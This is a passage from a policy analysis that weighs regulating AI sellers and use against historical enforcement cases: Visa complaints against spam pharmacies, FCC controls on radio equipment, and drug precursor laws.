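*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied a larger attempt. Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and other high-risk sellers in June 2011, and from November owners of drug and software brands made targeted complaints. A brand owner would buy from a shop and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. The researchers had records of about 170 complaints.

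Researchers attempted 676 orders from 25 pharmacy programs and 15 pirated software programs over more than two years, and 429 succeeded. Most accounts that received a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then checked what happened to the next order from the same program.

| Next order after an account went out of use | Pharmacies, no complaint | Pharmacies, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
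|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
| No further successful order | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

After a complaint, software programs were about twice as likely to stop taking orders. Pharmacies were slightly less likely to stop, and mostly moved to another bank. The numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused orders only because they recognised the researchers. Still, the table suggests that complaints shut down part of the software trade and mainly displaced the pharmacy trade.

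Posts the researchers read on underground forums support this. In November 2011 the operators of a software program called OEMPay told their advertisers that their bank had stopped working and that they were closing while they looked for another. Someone else wrote that all the software programs had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of a large software maker, which had complained about every program and then about each new account, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had no reason to accept the programs. The pharmacy business was larger and more profitable, and complaints about it were less thorough.

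Switching banks was expensive even for the pharmacies. A bank could hold back 10% of a seller's revenue for three to six months, and a program that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million. One pharmacy affiliate complained in March 2012 that Visa "is burning us with napalm".

### How the sellers adapted

Sellers tried to stop brand owners from making the test purchases their complaints depended on. Fourteen pharmacy programs phoned customers before accepting an order. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence, a credit card or a prescription, and some accepted only customers who had bought before. These checks drove real buyers away. After one program began requiring photo identification, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of his orders went through. An earlier study had found that repeat orders could make up 30% of sales, which gives an idea of how much a program lost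 by refusing new customers.

Only a brand's owner could complain that a shop was selling unauthorised copies, so two software sellers removed the complaining company's products and kept selling other companies' software through the same banks. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra and Cialis with generic versions, though their customers might not recognise the chemical names.

Sellers increasingly disguised their business from the card networks. In 2010 about 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, which identifies the type of business to the card network. Almost half were miscoded over the last eight months of the study, for example as payments to grocery stores, and about 70% were miscoded over the last two months. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Banks closed these accounts quickly when they discovered them, and anyone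 could report them, not only brand owners.

Other sellers turned to Western Union, cheques drawn electronically on the buyer's account, or cash on delivery. Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently without success. Bitcoin is much easier to buy than it was in 2012, so losing a card account may hurt an online seller less now.

### Displacement

In the spam trade, displacement meant that sellers moved to banks in other countries, switched to other products or took payment in riskier ways. A count of closed accounts would have made each of these moves look like a success. To measure reduction, a regulator has to track what buyers do, including those who find a new seller or learn to do without one. McCoy and colleagues followed accounts and orders, so they cannot say how many fewer pills people bought.

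A rule can still be useful when sellers find a way around it, if the new route is worse for them. Every prescription scan and miscoded payment cost the sellers money or customers, while an undercover purchase cost a few tens of dollars. The comparison with AI is least helpful for free products. A pirate software shop had to collect money from strangers, who paid by card. A site that gives away a model, or runs on cryptocurrency donations, can ignore Visa, so the regulator would have to go to its host, its app store or the search engines that send it visitors.

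Enforcing a rule on selling AI tools also depends partly on who has a reason to complain. Brand owners made hundreds of test purchases because counterfeiters were taking their sales. The victim of a fake nude image has a reason to report the service that made it, if she can identify it. Buyers of hacking tools are unlikely to report them, so a regulator would have to make undercover purchases itself.

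### Who wants this approach for AI

The title of a 2026 essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, summarizes a common position well. Some supporters of this position would regulate sellers, while others would mainly punish individuals.

The clearest application of Kraakman's idea to AI is Stout's (2026) essay *Open Models, Closed Minds*, on the policy blog Truth on the Market. He proposes policing the firms that provide access to models, because they can see new accounts, payment signals and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. They may be what economists call "least-cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent misuse most cheaply.

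Stout also argues that restrictions on services and transactions have a better chance in court than bans on the files. Putting a Chinese company on the US Entity List restricts exports to that company but does not stop an American from downloading its model. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions.

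Stout's own example shows how easy such a gate can be to get around. Anthropic found that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, even though the company had a strong commercial reason to stop them. Stout argues that governments should press companies to improve their security before restricting anyone else's models. He accepts that people will run open models privately, and wants them to, because he thinks cheap local models are the only economical way to protect billions of devices from attack.

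The venture capital firm a16z, which has a financial stake in AI companies, proposes a different rule in *Regulate AI Use Not AI Development*. The rule would punish whoever breaks the law with AI, just as the law punishes people who attack others with hammers but doesn't specially regulate making hammers. For private users, this rule on conduct brings back the first row of the arithmetic table unless a victim reports the crime. It would also do little about a seller whose product is lawful until a customer misuses it.

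In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, Howard specifies healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure as areas where AI usage should be regulated. Hospitals and courts are mostly large, visible institutions, so rules there are relatively easy to enforce. Those rules would not cover an anonymous website that sells fake nudes.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw on their experience building DBOT, a system of cooperating AI agents that values companies. They think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees of good behaviour from current AI, so they want legislation and company self-monitoring to cover its use and consequences. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues more modestly that managing risk in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks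 of the most advanced models, and that the developers of those models cannot do it alone.

### Who rejects it

Some critics think rules on products come too late. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, want rules for research and testing, because accidents like the one with Muse Spark can happen before a company releases a model. In the summer of 2026, badly designed experiments at AI companies also led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. This is a strong objection to regulating only deployment, but it concerns a few companies that a government can easily find, and it gives little guidance on what to do once a capability has reached the public.

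A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) would instead regulate large AI developers as companies, as American law already does in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. It argues that rules on models or uses may miss the most distinctive dangers of frontier development, though it does not exclude other rules. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, also prefers to regulate the companies that build models and the data and computing power they control. He objects that product law judges whether a harm is acceptable, while governments must weigh AI's harms in one area against its benefits in another. Under product law, helping many other people does not excuse a company from liability for one injury.

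Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, writes in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that regulating AI only by use sounds friendlier to markets but often covers far more activity (*What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*). A rule on the largest models affects a few developers, while a rule on AI in medicine, lending and hiring affects every clinic, bank and employer that uses it. Limiting the rule to large-scale suppliers would reduce this burden, and a later section covers how to draw that limit.

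Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, would keep rules on models and add others for systems, companies, agents and cloud services. They explain why a developer cannot foresee everything its model will do. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown software flaw. Using more computation when running a weaker model can also close part of the gap with a stronger one. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although Gemini was generally the better model. A regulator who looks only at models will miss abilities that product builders add later, but private users who can pay for the computing power can add many of them too.

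## What does the policing of radio equipment show?

For decades American law has controlled who may sell radio equipment and how people may use it, but has mostly not restricted who may own it. The controls on sellers have kept most ordinary radios within technical limits, but people who wanted to exceed the limits usually managed to. Inspectors could at least track them down, because an illegal transmitter has to give off a signal.

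### What the law forbids

Section 301 of the Communications Act of 1934, in the U.S. Code's *Title 47*, requires a licence to transmit by radio. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues the licences, but its rules let people use low-power devices such as Wi-Fi routers without one. Under Section 302a, the FCC sets limits on the interference a device may cause, and nobody may make, import, sell, offer for sale, ship or use a device that breaks them.

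Much of the enforcement happens before a sale. A company that wants to sell a new model of transmitter normally has it tested and gets an identification number, the FCC ID. The company may not market the model until it is approved, and a summary of the rules from the UN's space office, UNOOSA (2014), counts leasing and advertising as marketing. Customs officers can also stop goods at the border. HSToday's *CBP Grounds Over 4,000 RC Drones From China* describes a shipment of 4,619 toy drones, worth about $15 each, that officers seized after finding that they did not meet FCC labelling requirements.

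Section 302a does not forbid owning a device. Someone who keeps an old signal jammer, which blocks phones and other radio devices, therefore commits no offence under that section, although they may have committed one when they bought it. Rosenworcel (2022), in *Statement of Chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel*, named almost the same forbidden acts when she explained the ban on jammers. The FCC (2014) told jammer users to stop operating them but only "strongly encourage[d]" them to hand the devices in. However, the FCC's *Consumer Alert* warns that anyone who orders a jammer from abroad becomes its importer and has broken the law, and section 510 of the Act lets the government seize a device that someone possesses with the intent to break these rules.

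### Citizens band radio

Citizens band (CB) is a short-range two-way radio service that the FCC opened in 1958 on frequencies that were cheap to use. Users needed a licence, but the FCC did not ask them to show why they needed a radio, and by 1975 an examiner spent about two minutes on each application. After the 1973–74 oil embargo led to a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, truck drivers used CB to warn each other about police, and the public began using it too. The number of licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million in the first half of 1975, according to *Actions Taken or Needed To Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. *C B Radio* (1976), an article by FCC commissioner Quello, put new applications at about 600,000 a month.

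Many CB users never applied for a licence. The FCC thought about a third of serious violators had no licence, and other estimates ran from 50% to 80%. When inspectors checked trucks with CB sets, nearly 57% of the operators were unlicensed. In fiscal year 1975 the FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB, more than half of all its complaints about radio interference.

The penalties made this worse, because the FCC could fine only people who had a licence. Everyone else normally got a warning letter, so applying for a licence, as the law required, made a user easier to punish. Even licensed users had little to fear. In fiscal year 1974 the FCC issued 1,159 fines, roughly one for every thousand licences, and it routinely cut the standard fine from $100 to $25. Over three years it assessed $488,000 and collected about $106,000. It could refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department, but federal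 prosecutors disliked suing for such small sums. This resembles the earlier calculation about a million private holders of a forbidden model, in which no realistic penalty deters anyone.

Finding the violators was possible but slow. The FCC planned 13 travelling teams with direction-finding equipment but had money for four. Engineers spent several evenings in a city, and locating one violator took up to an hour in the operations GAO observed. GAO thought the teams' effect wore off after they left. It also criticised the FCC for measuring success on Sunday evenings, when people might use their radios differently anyway.

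The FCC also tried to control the equipment. In January 1975 it banned the import, sale and use of amplifiers that could raise a CB set to about ten times its legal power and cost less than $85. It also considered requiring new sets to transmit an identifying code automatically. Its staff expected that it would take six to eight years for most sets to have the code, because nobody would refit the old ones, and that some owners would disable it.

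In 1983 the FCC stopped requiring CB licences. The licence had little value compared with its administrative cost, and ending it would save more than $360,000 a year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio*. Up to 30 million sets had been in use at the peak in 1979. *Rebel Convoys*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, treats the end of licensing as a victory for civil disobedience, since no more than half of CB users had been licensed even at the height of the fad. But violations fell mainly because casual users got bored or tired of crowded channels, so the decline is weak evidence for either side's theory of enforcement.

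The rules on equipment outlasted the CB licence. The FCC still requires certification for every transmitter and forbids users to attach an amplifier. The rules work best on people like those an FCC investigator described to the Monitor, who "just bought a radio, plugged it in" and copied what they heard. They work less well on determined users, and in 2010 ARRL, the national association of amateur radio operators, was still complaining about modified and imported CB sets on its members' frequencies.

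### Signal jammers

Almost nobody except authorised federal agencies may lawfully use a jammer in the United States. The FCC (2020) allows no exception for a home, a classroom or a car, because a jammer can block emergency calls. This near-total ban makes cases against sellers simple to judge, and the FCC has imposed much larger fines on sellers than on users. The dates and amounts below come mostly from *Information About GPS Jamming*, an archived government page.

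| Date | Target | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | Two companies that used jammers at their worksites | $144,000 and $125,000 |
| August 2013 | A driver whose GPS jammer disrupted an aviation safety system near Newark Airport | Nearly $32,000 (proposed) |
| May 2016 | CTS Technology, a Chinese manufacturer and online retailer | $34,912,500 |

CTS had marketed 285 models of jammer to Americans for more than two years. The FCC applied the maximum fine to each model, as the Benton Institute's *FCC Plans $34.9 Million Fine Against Chinese Online Retailer* reported when the agency first proposed the penalty. That works out at $122,500 per model. Pursuing small sellers takes more effort and brings in less money. In May 2012 FCC staff found a single jammer on Craigslist for $249 and emailed the seller that day, according to the agency's order to him (FCC, 2012).

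Jammers remained available. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) describes burglars who use Wi-Fi jammers to disable alarms and security cameras. In June 2025 the Department of Homeland Security said that smuggling of Chinese-made jammers had risen 830% since 2021, according to The Washington Times (2025). Some of the rise may come from better inspections, since officials can count only the smuggling they detect, but it is hard to reconcile with a shrinking market.

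Several states have responded with laws against individuals. Indiana made it a felony to use a jammer against critical infrastructure or public safety communications, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025). California's law, signed in October 2025, also covers buying a jammer, but BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum fine for a first offence at $500. A New York State Senate (2026) bill would cover possession, while a draft from the Oregon Legislature (2024) would punish possession only if the owner intended to use the jammer for burglary or theft. Under Oregon's draft, police could charge a burglar caught with a jammer without having to search for every jammer in the state.

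In September 2025, the FCC proposed letting prisons jam smuggled phones. Gomez asked for a pilot programme first, partly because the proposal would make it legal to sell jamming equipment to non-federal buyers in the United States.

### Scanners that could hear phone calls

Early mobile phones sent conversations as ordinary radio signals, which anyone could hear with a suitable scanner, a receiver that searches through many frequencies. Congress responded in 1992 by adding a rule on scanners to section 302a. It gave the FCC 180 days from 28 October to stop approving any scanner that could receive cellular frequencies, that users could readily alter to do so, or that could be fitted with a decoder for digital calls. From about spring 1994, a year after the FCC's rules took effect, it was illegal to manufacture such scanners in the United States or import them for use there.

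The provision did not require owners to give up the scanners they had, and buyers had well over a year's notice before production stopped. The rule could reduce the supply only as old sets broke, and it did not protect calls from sets that still worked. Phone companies later encrypted calls, which made old and new scanners equally useless for listening to them.

A rule against products capable of "readily being altered by the user" would be hard to comply with if a legislature applied it to AI. A company could make a scanner harder to modify by changing its circuits, but the developer of an open-weight model has no comparable way to stop users from removing its safeguards.

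### Pirate radio

A pirate station broadcasts on or next to the AM and FM bands without a licence. Unlike someone with a scanner, its operator wants strangers to hear the signal, so the FCC can find the station, but keeping it off the air is harder. Congress passed the PIRATE Act in January 2020, raising the maximum fine to $100,000 a day and $2 million in total, with later increases for inflation. The Act also requires annual sweeps of the five markets with the most pirate stations. The FCC was still waiting for funding when it wrote its *PIRATE Act Report to Congress* (2022), and the sweeps began late that year.

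In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the FCC issued six final fines totalling about $3.55 million and proposed ten more, according to its *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). One man in North Miami, Fabrice Polynice, accounted for $2.39 million of that. Three other operators settled for $6,000 or $10,000 each and promised to stay off the air for twenty years. If they break the settlements, they owe between $34,000 and $587,775 more. This is a sensible way to punish people who cannot pay millions, because they still risk owing more after the first payment.

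The large fines are also hard to collect. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that FCC fines are constitutional because they are not binding on their own. Someone who refuses to pay owes nothing until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, as the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains. The department has five years to sue and may decide a case is not worth its time, much as prosecutors did with CB fines in the 1970s.

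The PIRATE Act therefore gave the FCC power over landlords too. A station needs a place for its transmitter and antenna, and the building's owner is easier to find than the broadcaster and has more to lose. An owner who knowingly allows a pirate station to continue after a warning can be fined up to $2,453,218, according to the law firm Pillsbury's newsletter, *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2025). This is a clear case of the gatekeeper liability that Kraakman described.

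The FCC sent 45 such warnings in fiscal year 2023 and 41 in 2024, according to Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year*. It sent 28 in 2025. The drop might mean that fewer stations were operating, or only that the FCC looked at fewer buildings. The FCC hired no new staff under the Act in 2025. In its report to Congress, it listed no fines against landlords and acknowledged that stations often stop for a while and then return.

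### Routers and software-defined radio

In older radios, the circuits largely fixed the frequency and power. In a software-defined radio, a program sets them, so changing the program can turn a legal transmitter into an illegal one without any new parts. Hobbyists can buy general-purpose software-defined radio boards for a few hundred dollars. The equipment rules in section 302a suit this technology poorly, because a device tested in a laboratory may behave differently once its owner installs other software.

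Wi-Fi routers have the same problem on a larger scale. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains that countries allow Wi-Fi on different frequencies and at different power levels, and that making a separate model for each country would be very difficult for manufacturers. They often sell the same hardware everywhere and use a country setting to choose the limits.

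In 2014 the FCC revised its rules for Wi-Fi in the 5 GHz band, parts of which weather radars also use. It required manufacturers to secure the software that controls the radio, and in March 2015 it published detailed security requirements. The cheapest way to comply was to block all firmware (the software built into a device) except the manufacturer's own. Many people install other firmware, such as the free OpenWrt, to add features or to fix security flaws after the manufacturer has stopped doing so. The digital rights group EFF describes the blocking of such firmware as an unintended consequence of the FCC's policy.

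The dispute peaked with the case of TP-Link, a router maker that had sold models in the United States with a country setting that users could change. Choosing another country let the router exceed its approved power on some 2.4 GHz channels. The Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation* reports that in August 2016 TP-Link admitted this, agreed to pay $200,000 and stopped selling the non-compliant units. Owners of routers already sold could download a fix, In Compliance Magazine reported, but it worked only if they chose to install it.

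The FCC also used the settlement to get TP-Link to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) notes that this was odd because the violation concerned the 2.4 GHz band, while the firmware dispute came from rules for 5 GHz. Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation* notes that TP-Link still had to take reasonable steps to stop users from exceeding the power limits. It therefore had to protect the radio settings without locking the whole device.

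A reader called mfuzzey, commenting on LWN's *TP-Link agrees to allow third-party firmware in FCC settlement* (2016), thought it fundamentally wrong to hold a manufacturer responsible for what its product could be modified to do, and argued that a person who changes a router to break the rules should answer for it. The objection is persuasive when a user writes or installs new firmware. It is weaker when the product's own menu includes the setting, because any customer might change it without knowing that this is illegal. Similarly, the objection would be weaker for an AI app with a switch that turns off its safeguards than for a model that a skilled user has retrained.

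### Imports and online marketplaces

Recent FCC rules have tightened control over sales but not over the use of equipment people already own. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that the government considers a security risk, including products from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In October 2025 it created a process for stopping the import and sale of listed equipment that it had already approved, while letting people continue to use what they had bought. In March 2026 it added new models of routers made abroad to the list, except those that the military or the Department of Homeland Security clears.

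The October rules still affected owners, because even a software update would have made a listed router forbidden equipment. The FCC had to waive these rules until 2029 so that existing routers could receive security fixes, according to its *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The same order, adopted in July, says that the marketing rules apply to online marketplaces that list other people's goods. With limited exceptions, these marketplaces must show a certified device's FCC ID where customers buy the device.

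By then the marketplaces had removed or blocked more than 3 million offers of listed equipment in six months, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces Six Months of Operation Clean Carts Success* (2026). Sellers misspelled brand names, altered pictures and put products in the wrong category to avoid detection. The number of offers is a poor measure of how many devices people stopped buying, because one seller can post the same product many times. In July 2026 the FCC also proposed fines against several companies that it suspected of selling disguised equipment and that had ignored its questions, according to Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026).

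### Which of these advantages an AI regulator would have

A radio inspector can find an offender without a search warrant or an informant because the illegal transmission can be traced to its source. A model running on a home computer sends out no such signal. Its output may become public, as when someone posts a fake image of a classmate, but the image does not lead back to the computer that made it. The nearest equivalent of a pirate station's landlord is the company that rents a user a server, which may also have a log of what the user did.

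Most people use whatever the shop sells, and this pattern carries over better to AI. CB users mostly kept the set they bought, and most router owners never change the firmware. Most AI use likewise goes through a developer's own service, so a rule on default settings would reach far more people than a rule on what experts do with weights. But moving away from the default is easier with AI. A CB user who wanted more power had to buy an amplifier and connect it, while someone who wants an unrestricted model can download one that a stranger has already altered.

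Approval at import is the part of radio regulation that transfers least well to AI, because model weights don't pass through a port where officials could hold them for checks. App stores and model repositories could check products much as online marketplaces now check FCC IDs, but they would need a register of approved AI products. Anyone who got a file directly from another person would bypass these checks.

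A ban on making and importing scanners or jammers also slowly reduces the number in use, even if nobody surrenders one, because the devices eventually break. Copied model weights do not wear out. A model may fall behind newer ones, but it will keep the capabilities that made the government want to restrict it.

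## What do controls on drug precursors show?

Almost every country bans possession of heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, but millions of people have them anyway. Governments therefore also control precursors, the chemicals used to make these drugs. Closing a large supplier has roughly halved hospital or treatment admissions for methamphetamine, but the market usually recovered within a few years. Limits on pharmacy purchases of precursors closed many home laboratories but left drug use about the same.

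### Why governments control the ingredients

Illegal drug makers are numerous and hide, but many depend on a few lawful factories. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are used in cold medicines, are also precursors of methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that making these chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so production is concentrated. A government can inspect the factories and wholesalers and stop their shipments. Over 18 months ending in 1995, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine on its way to drug cartels, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*.

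Because precursor chemicals have lawful uses, governments mostly try to keep them away from drug makers rather than ban them. If this works, the drug costs more to produce, its price rises and people buy less of it. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) point out in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* that costs stop rising once suppliers find a new source, perhaps in another country, or a new method.

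The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking made precursor control a worldwide policy. Its Article 12 sets up two lists of chemicals and requires member countries to monitor international trade in them, tell each other about suspicious orders, and provide for seizure where there is enough evidence that a shipment is meant for illegal production. For chemicals on the stricter list, an importing country can ask to be told about each shipment before it leaves. The article does not apply to finished medicines.

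American law at first left out finished medicines too. Congress then extended the controls in steps, from bulk powder to the cold tablets sold in pharmacies. The dates and limits below come mostly from *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024).

| In force | Federal law | What it controlled | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act | Bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and chemicals for making heroin and cocaine. Suppliers had to keep records and give 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. | Tablets and other processed forms |
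| August 1995 | Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act | Products whose only active ingredient was ephedrine | Ephedrine combined with other medicines |
| October 1996 and October 1997 | Methamphetamine Control Act | Combination products, then pseudoephedrine products | Blister packs |
| October 2001 | Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act | Purchases above 9 grams, where the threshold had been 24 | Blister packs |
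| April and September 2006 | Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 | All retail sales: 3.6 grams a day per customer, photo identification, a logbook, and storage behind the counter or in a locked cabinet | Small purchases by many different people |

After each of the earlier laws, producers switched to whatever was still uncontrolled, and by the early 2000s many small laboratories were using cold medicine. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states passed their own limits on selling it. Oregon began requiring a prescription in July 2006, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. Both states dropped the requirement in January 2022.

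### Cutting off large suppliers

In 2003 James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu published a study of methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. They used a statistical model to predict admissions from the earlier trend and seasonal pattern, then measured how far actual admissions departed from the prediction after each federal precursor rule took effect. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule, by 48% to 71% across the three states after the August 1995 rule, and by 25% to 77% after the October 1997 rule. The 1996 rule had no measurable effect, possibly because large producers rarely used the products it covered.

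Reuter and Caulkins checked these results against other evidence, since a real fall in drug use should show up in more than one place. Emergency departments across the country recorded 30% to 40% fewer methamphetamine cases in the year after each of the three successful rules. But in 1989 their cocaine, heroin and marijuana cases also fell sharply. The 1989 Act covered chemicals for cocaine and heroin, so it might explain part of those declines, but it could not have affected marijuana. Colombia and the United States had also begun a major crackdown on the cocaine trade that summer. After the 1997 rule, the share of arrested people who tested positive for methamphetamine fell in only one of the five cities with the highest rates. Reuter and Caulkins concluded that the 1997 effect may have been modest and that something else may have caused part of the 1989 effect.

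The evidence is strongest for the 1995 fall. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) covers the same period in California, when the government shut down suppliers who were diverting precursors to drug makers.

| Measure | Change after mid-1995 | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | About 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | About 18 months |
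| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35% | About 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | About 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but property and violent crime did not fall substantially. Pollack, in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*, writes that these gains did not last because suppliers had many ways to find new manufacturing processes.

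Cunningham and Liu attribute the fall to the August 1995 rule, while Dobkin and Nicosia attribute it to the enforcement against suppliers. Because the two came at about the same time, researchers cannot tell from one collapse in the market which of them caused it. The price evidence is also inconsistent, since the national figures that Reuter and Caulkins used show no rise in 1995. A rise that lasted less than four months in one state could easily disappear in a national average.

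The size of the first drop is a poor measure of the total benefit. If admissions fall by 50% and then return to normal at a steady rate over 18 months, the number avoided equals four and a half months of ordinary admissions. Reuter and Caulkins made the general point that the benefit depends on the whole period of reduced harm, while the burden on lawful businesses and patients may continue for as long as the rule does.

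Something similar happened in Mexico in 2007. The authorities moved against Unimed Pharm Chem, a company they suspected of importing pseudoephedrine illegally, and seized more than $200 million in cash. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas. The number of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%, and had only partly recovered several years later. Mexico banned pseudoephedrine completely in 2008, but the ban had much less effect, probably because the largest illegal supplier had already gone.

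In *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) collected 26 studies of 37 rules and enforcement actions in five countries and judged 14 of the 37 effective.

| Type of action | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Limits on retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closing a company that diverted chemicals | 2 | 2 |

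Two closures are a small sample, and researchers may have chosen to study them because their effects were already obvious. Giommoni and colleagues count the August 1995 rule and the 1995 company closure as separate successes, although both probably reflect the same decline. Several of the retail limits counted as successes reduced only the number of laboratories that police found.

The results for cocaine look even better but are harder to believe. In 2006 the United States began to control a chemical that producers use to process cocaine, and Cunningham's team found that the price then doubled and past-month use fell by 29%, with little recovery over at least seven years. Giommoni objects that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a coca field to an American street, so a rule on an early stage of production should not have changed street prices immediately. Colombia had also changed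 its strategy in 2006 to target laboratories and shipments, and its cocaine seizures rose by 60% over the next three years. The drug policy researcher Jonathan Caulkins has written that this work must be either the most important drug policy research of the century or wrong. European data could help settle the matter, because Europe also gets its cocaine from South America and should have had the same shortage.

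### Limits on pharmacy sales

The state laws of 2004 to 2006 are easier to evaluate because states adopted them at different times. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg compared changes in states that had just adopted a limit with changes in states that had not yet adopted one. Police were already finding fewer laboratories across the country before most of the laws began, so a before-and-after count would have included that decline in the laws' apparent effect.

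The laws reduced the number of laboratories police discovered by an estimated 36%, or about five a month in an average state. The number of laboratories that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The estimated fall for the largest laboratories, 22%, was not statistically significant. Total production capacity in the states fell by about a quarter.

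The number of laboratories may have fallen somewhat more than the number discovered. The laws required pharmacies to record buyers' names, and some police departments visited people whose names appeared repeatedly, so each remaining laboratory may have been easier to find. If the number of laboratories halved while the chance of finding each one rose by 10%, discoveries would fall by only 45%.

Despite this, people seem to have used as much methamphetamine as before. The estimated change in price ranged from a fall of about $2 a gram to a rise of about $3, compared with an average price of about $49. Purity rose slightly, if it changed at all. Dobkin and colleagues found no significant change in positive drug tests among employees or hospital patients, or in drug arrests. These groups don't represent everyone who uses drugs, and the workplace data ended in April 2006, but a large drop in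 use would probably have shown up in at least one of the three measures.

The most likely explanation is that small laboratories supplied only a minority of the market. The DEA estimated that laboratories able to make less than ten pounds at a time produced about 35% of the methamphetamine that Americans consumed in 2004. Closing them still prevented fires and toxic waste in people's homes, which Dobkin and colleagues consider a success in itself. But the controls also required people to show identification to buy some cold medicines.

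Prescription rules produced the same pattern. *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only* (Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues, 2012) found no significant effect in Oregon, where police were already finding few laboratories when the rule began. In Mississippi, laboratory discoveries fell by about 29 a month, or 50%, with no comparable fall in nearby states. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) compared Mississippi with an artificial state constructed to resemble it. It also found fewer laboratories, but no effect on the price of methamphetamine.

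Even the reduction in laboratories did not last everywhere. Some groups got around the purchase limits by "smurfing", in which many people each buy a small legal amount and then pool it. GAO found that this was one reason laboratory incidents began rising again after falling steeply in the mid-2000s, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access*.

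### Displacement to Mexico

Large producers in Mexico did not buy their ingredients from American pharmacies, so they sold more when American production became more difficult. Freylejer and Orr estimated in 2023 that the state controls raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%. Imports then rose from about 60% of the market to between 75% and 85% near the southern border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it. This switch removed 62% to 83% of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused. Freylejer and Orr still found that prices rose by 30% to 55%, while Dobkin and colleagues found no rise, but both results mean that buyers had another source.

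Mexico's own restrictions on precursors then pushed Mexican producers to different chemical routes, and for a while the methamphetamine sold in the United States was less potent. But the producers improved. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, a hospital study, reports that in DEA purchases the price of a pure gram fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015, while purity rose from 56% to 92%. By then, the drug was cheaper and purer than before the controls.

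Displacement can also change who runs the trade. When the Czech Republic tightened its rules on cold medicines in 2009, most of its methamphetamine came from small producers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no fall afterwards in arrests or in poisonings that needed hospital treatment, but more involvement by organised crime and foreign groups. Organised groups could bring in the ingredients from neighbouring countries with weaker rules, which would have been hard for someone cooking for a few friends.

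### Did the fentanyl trade suffer a supply shock?

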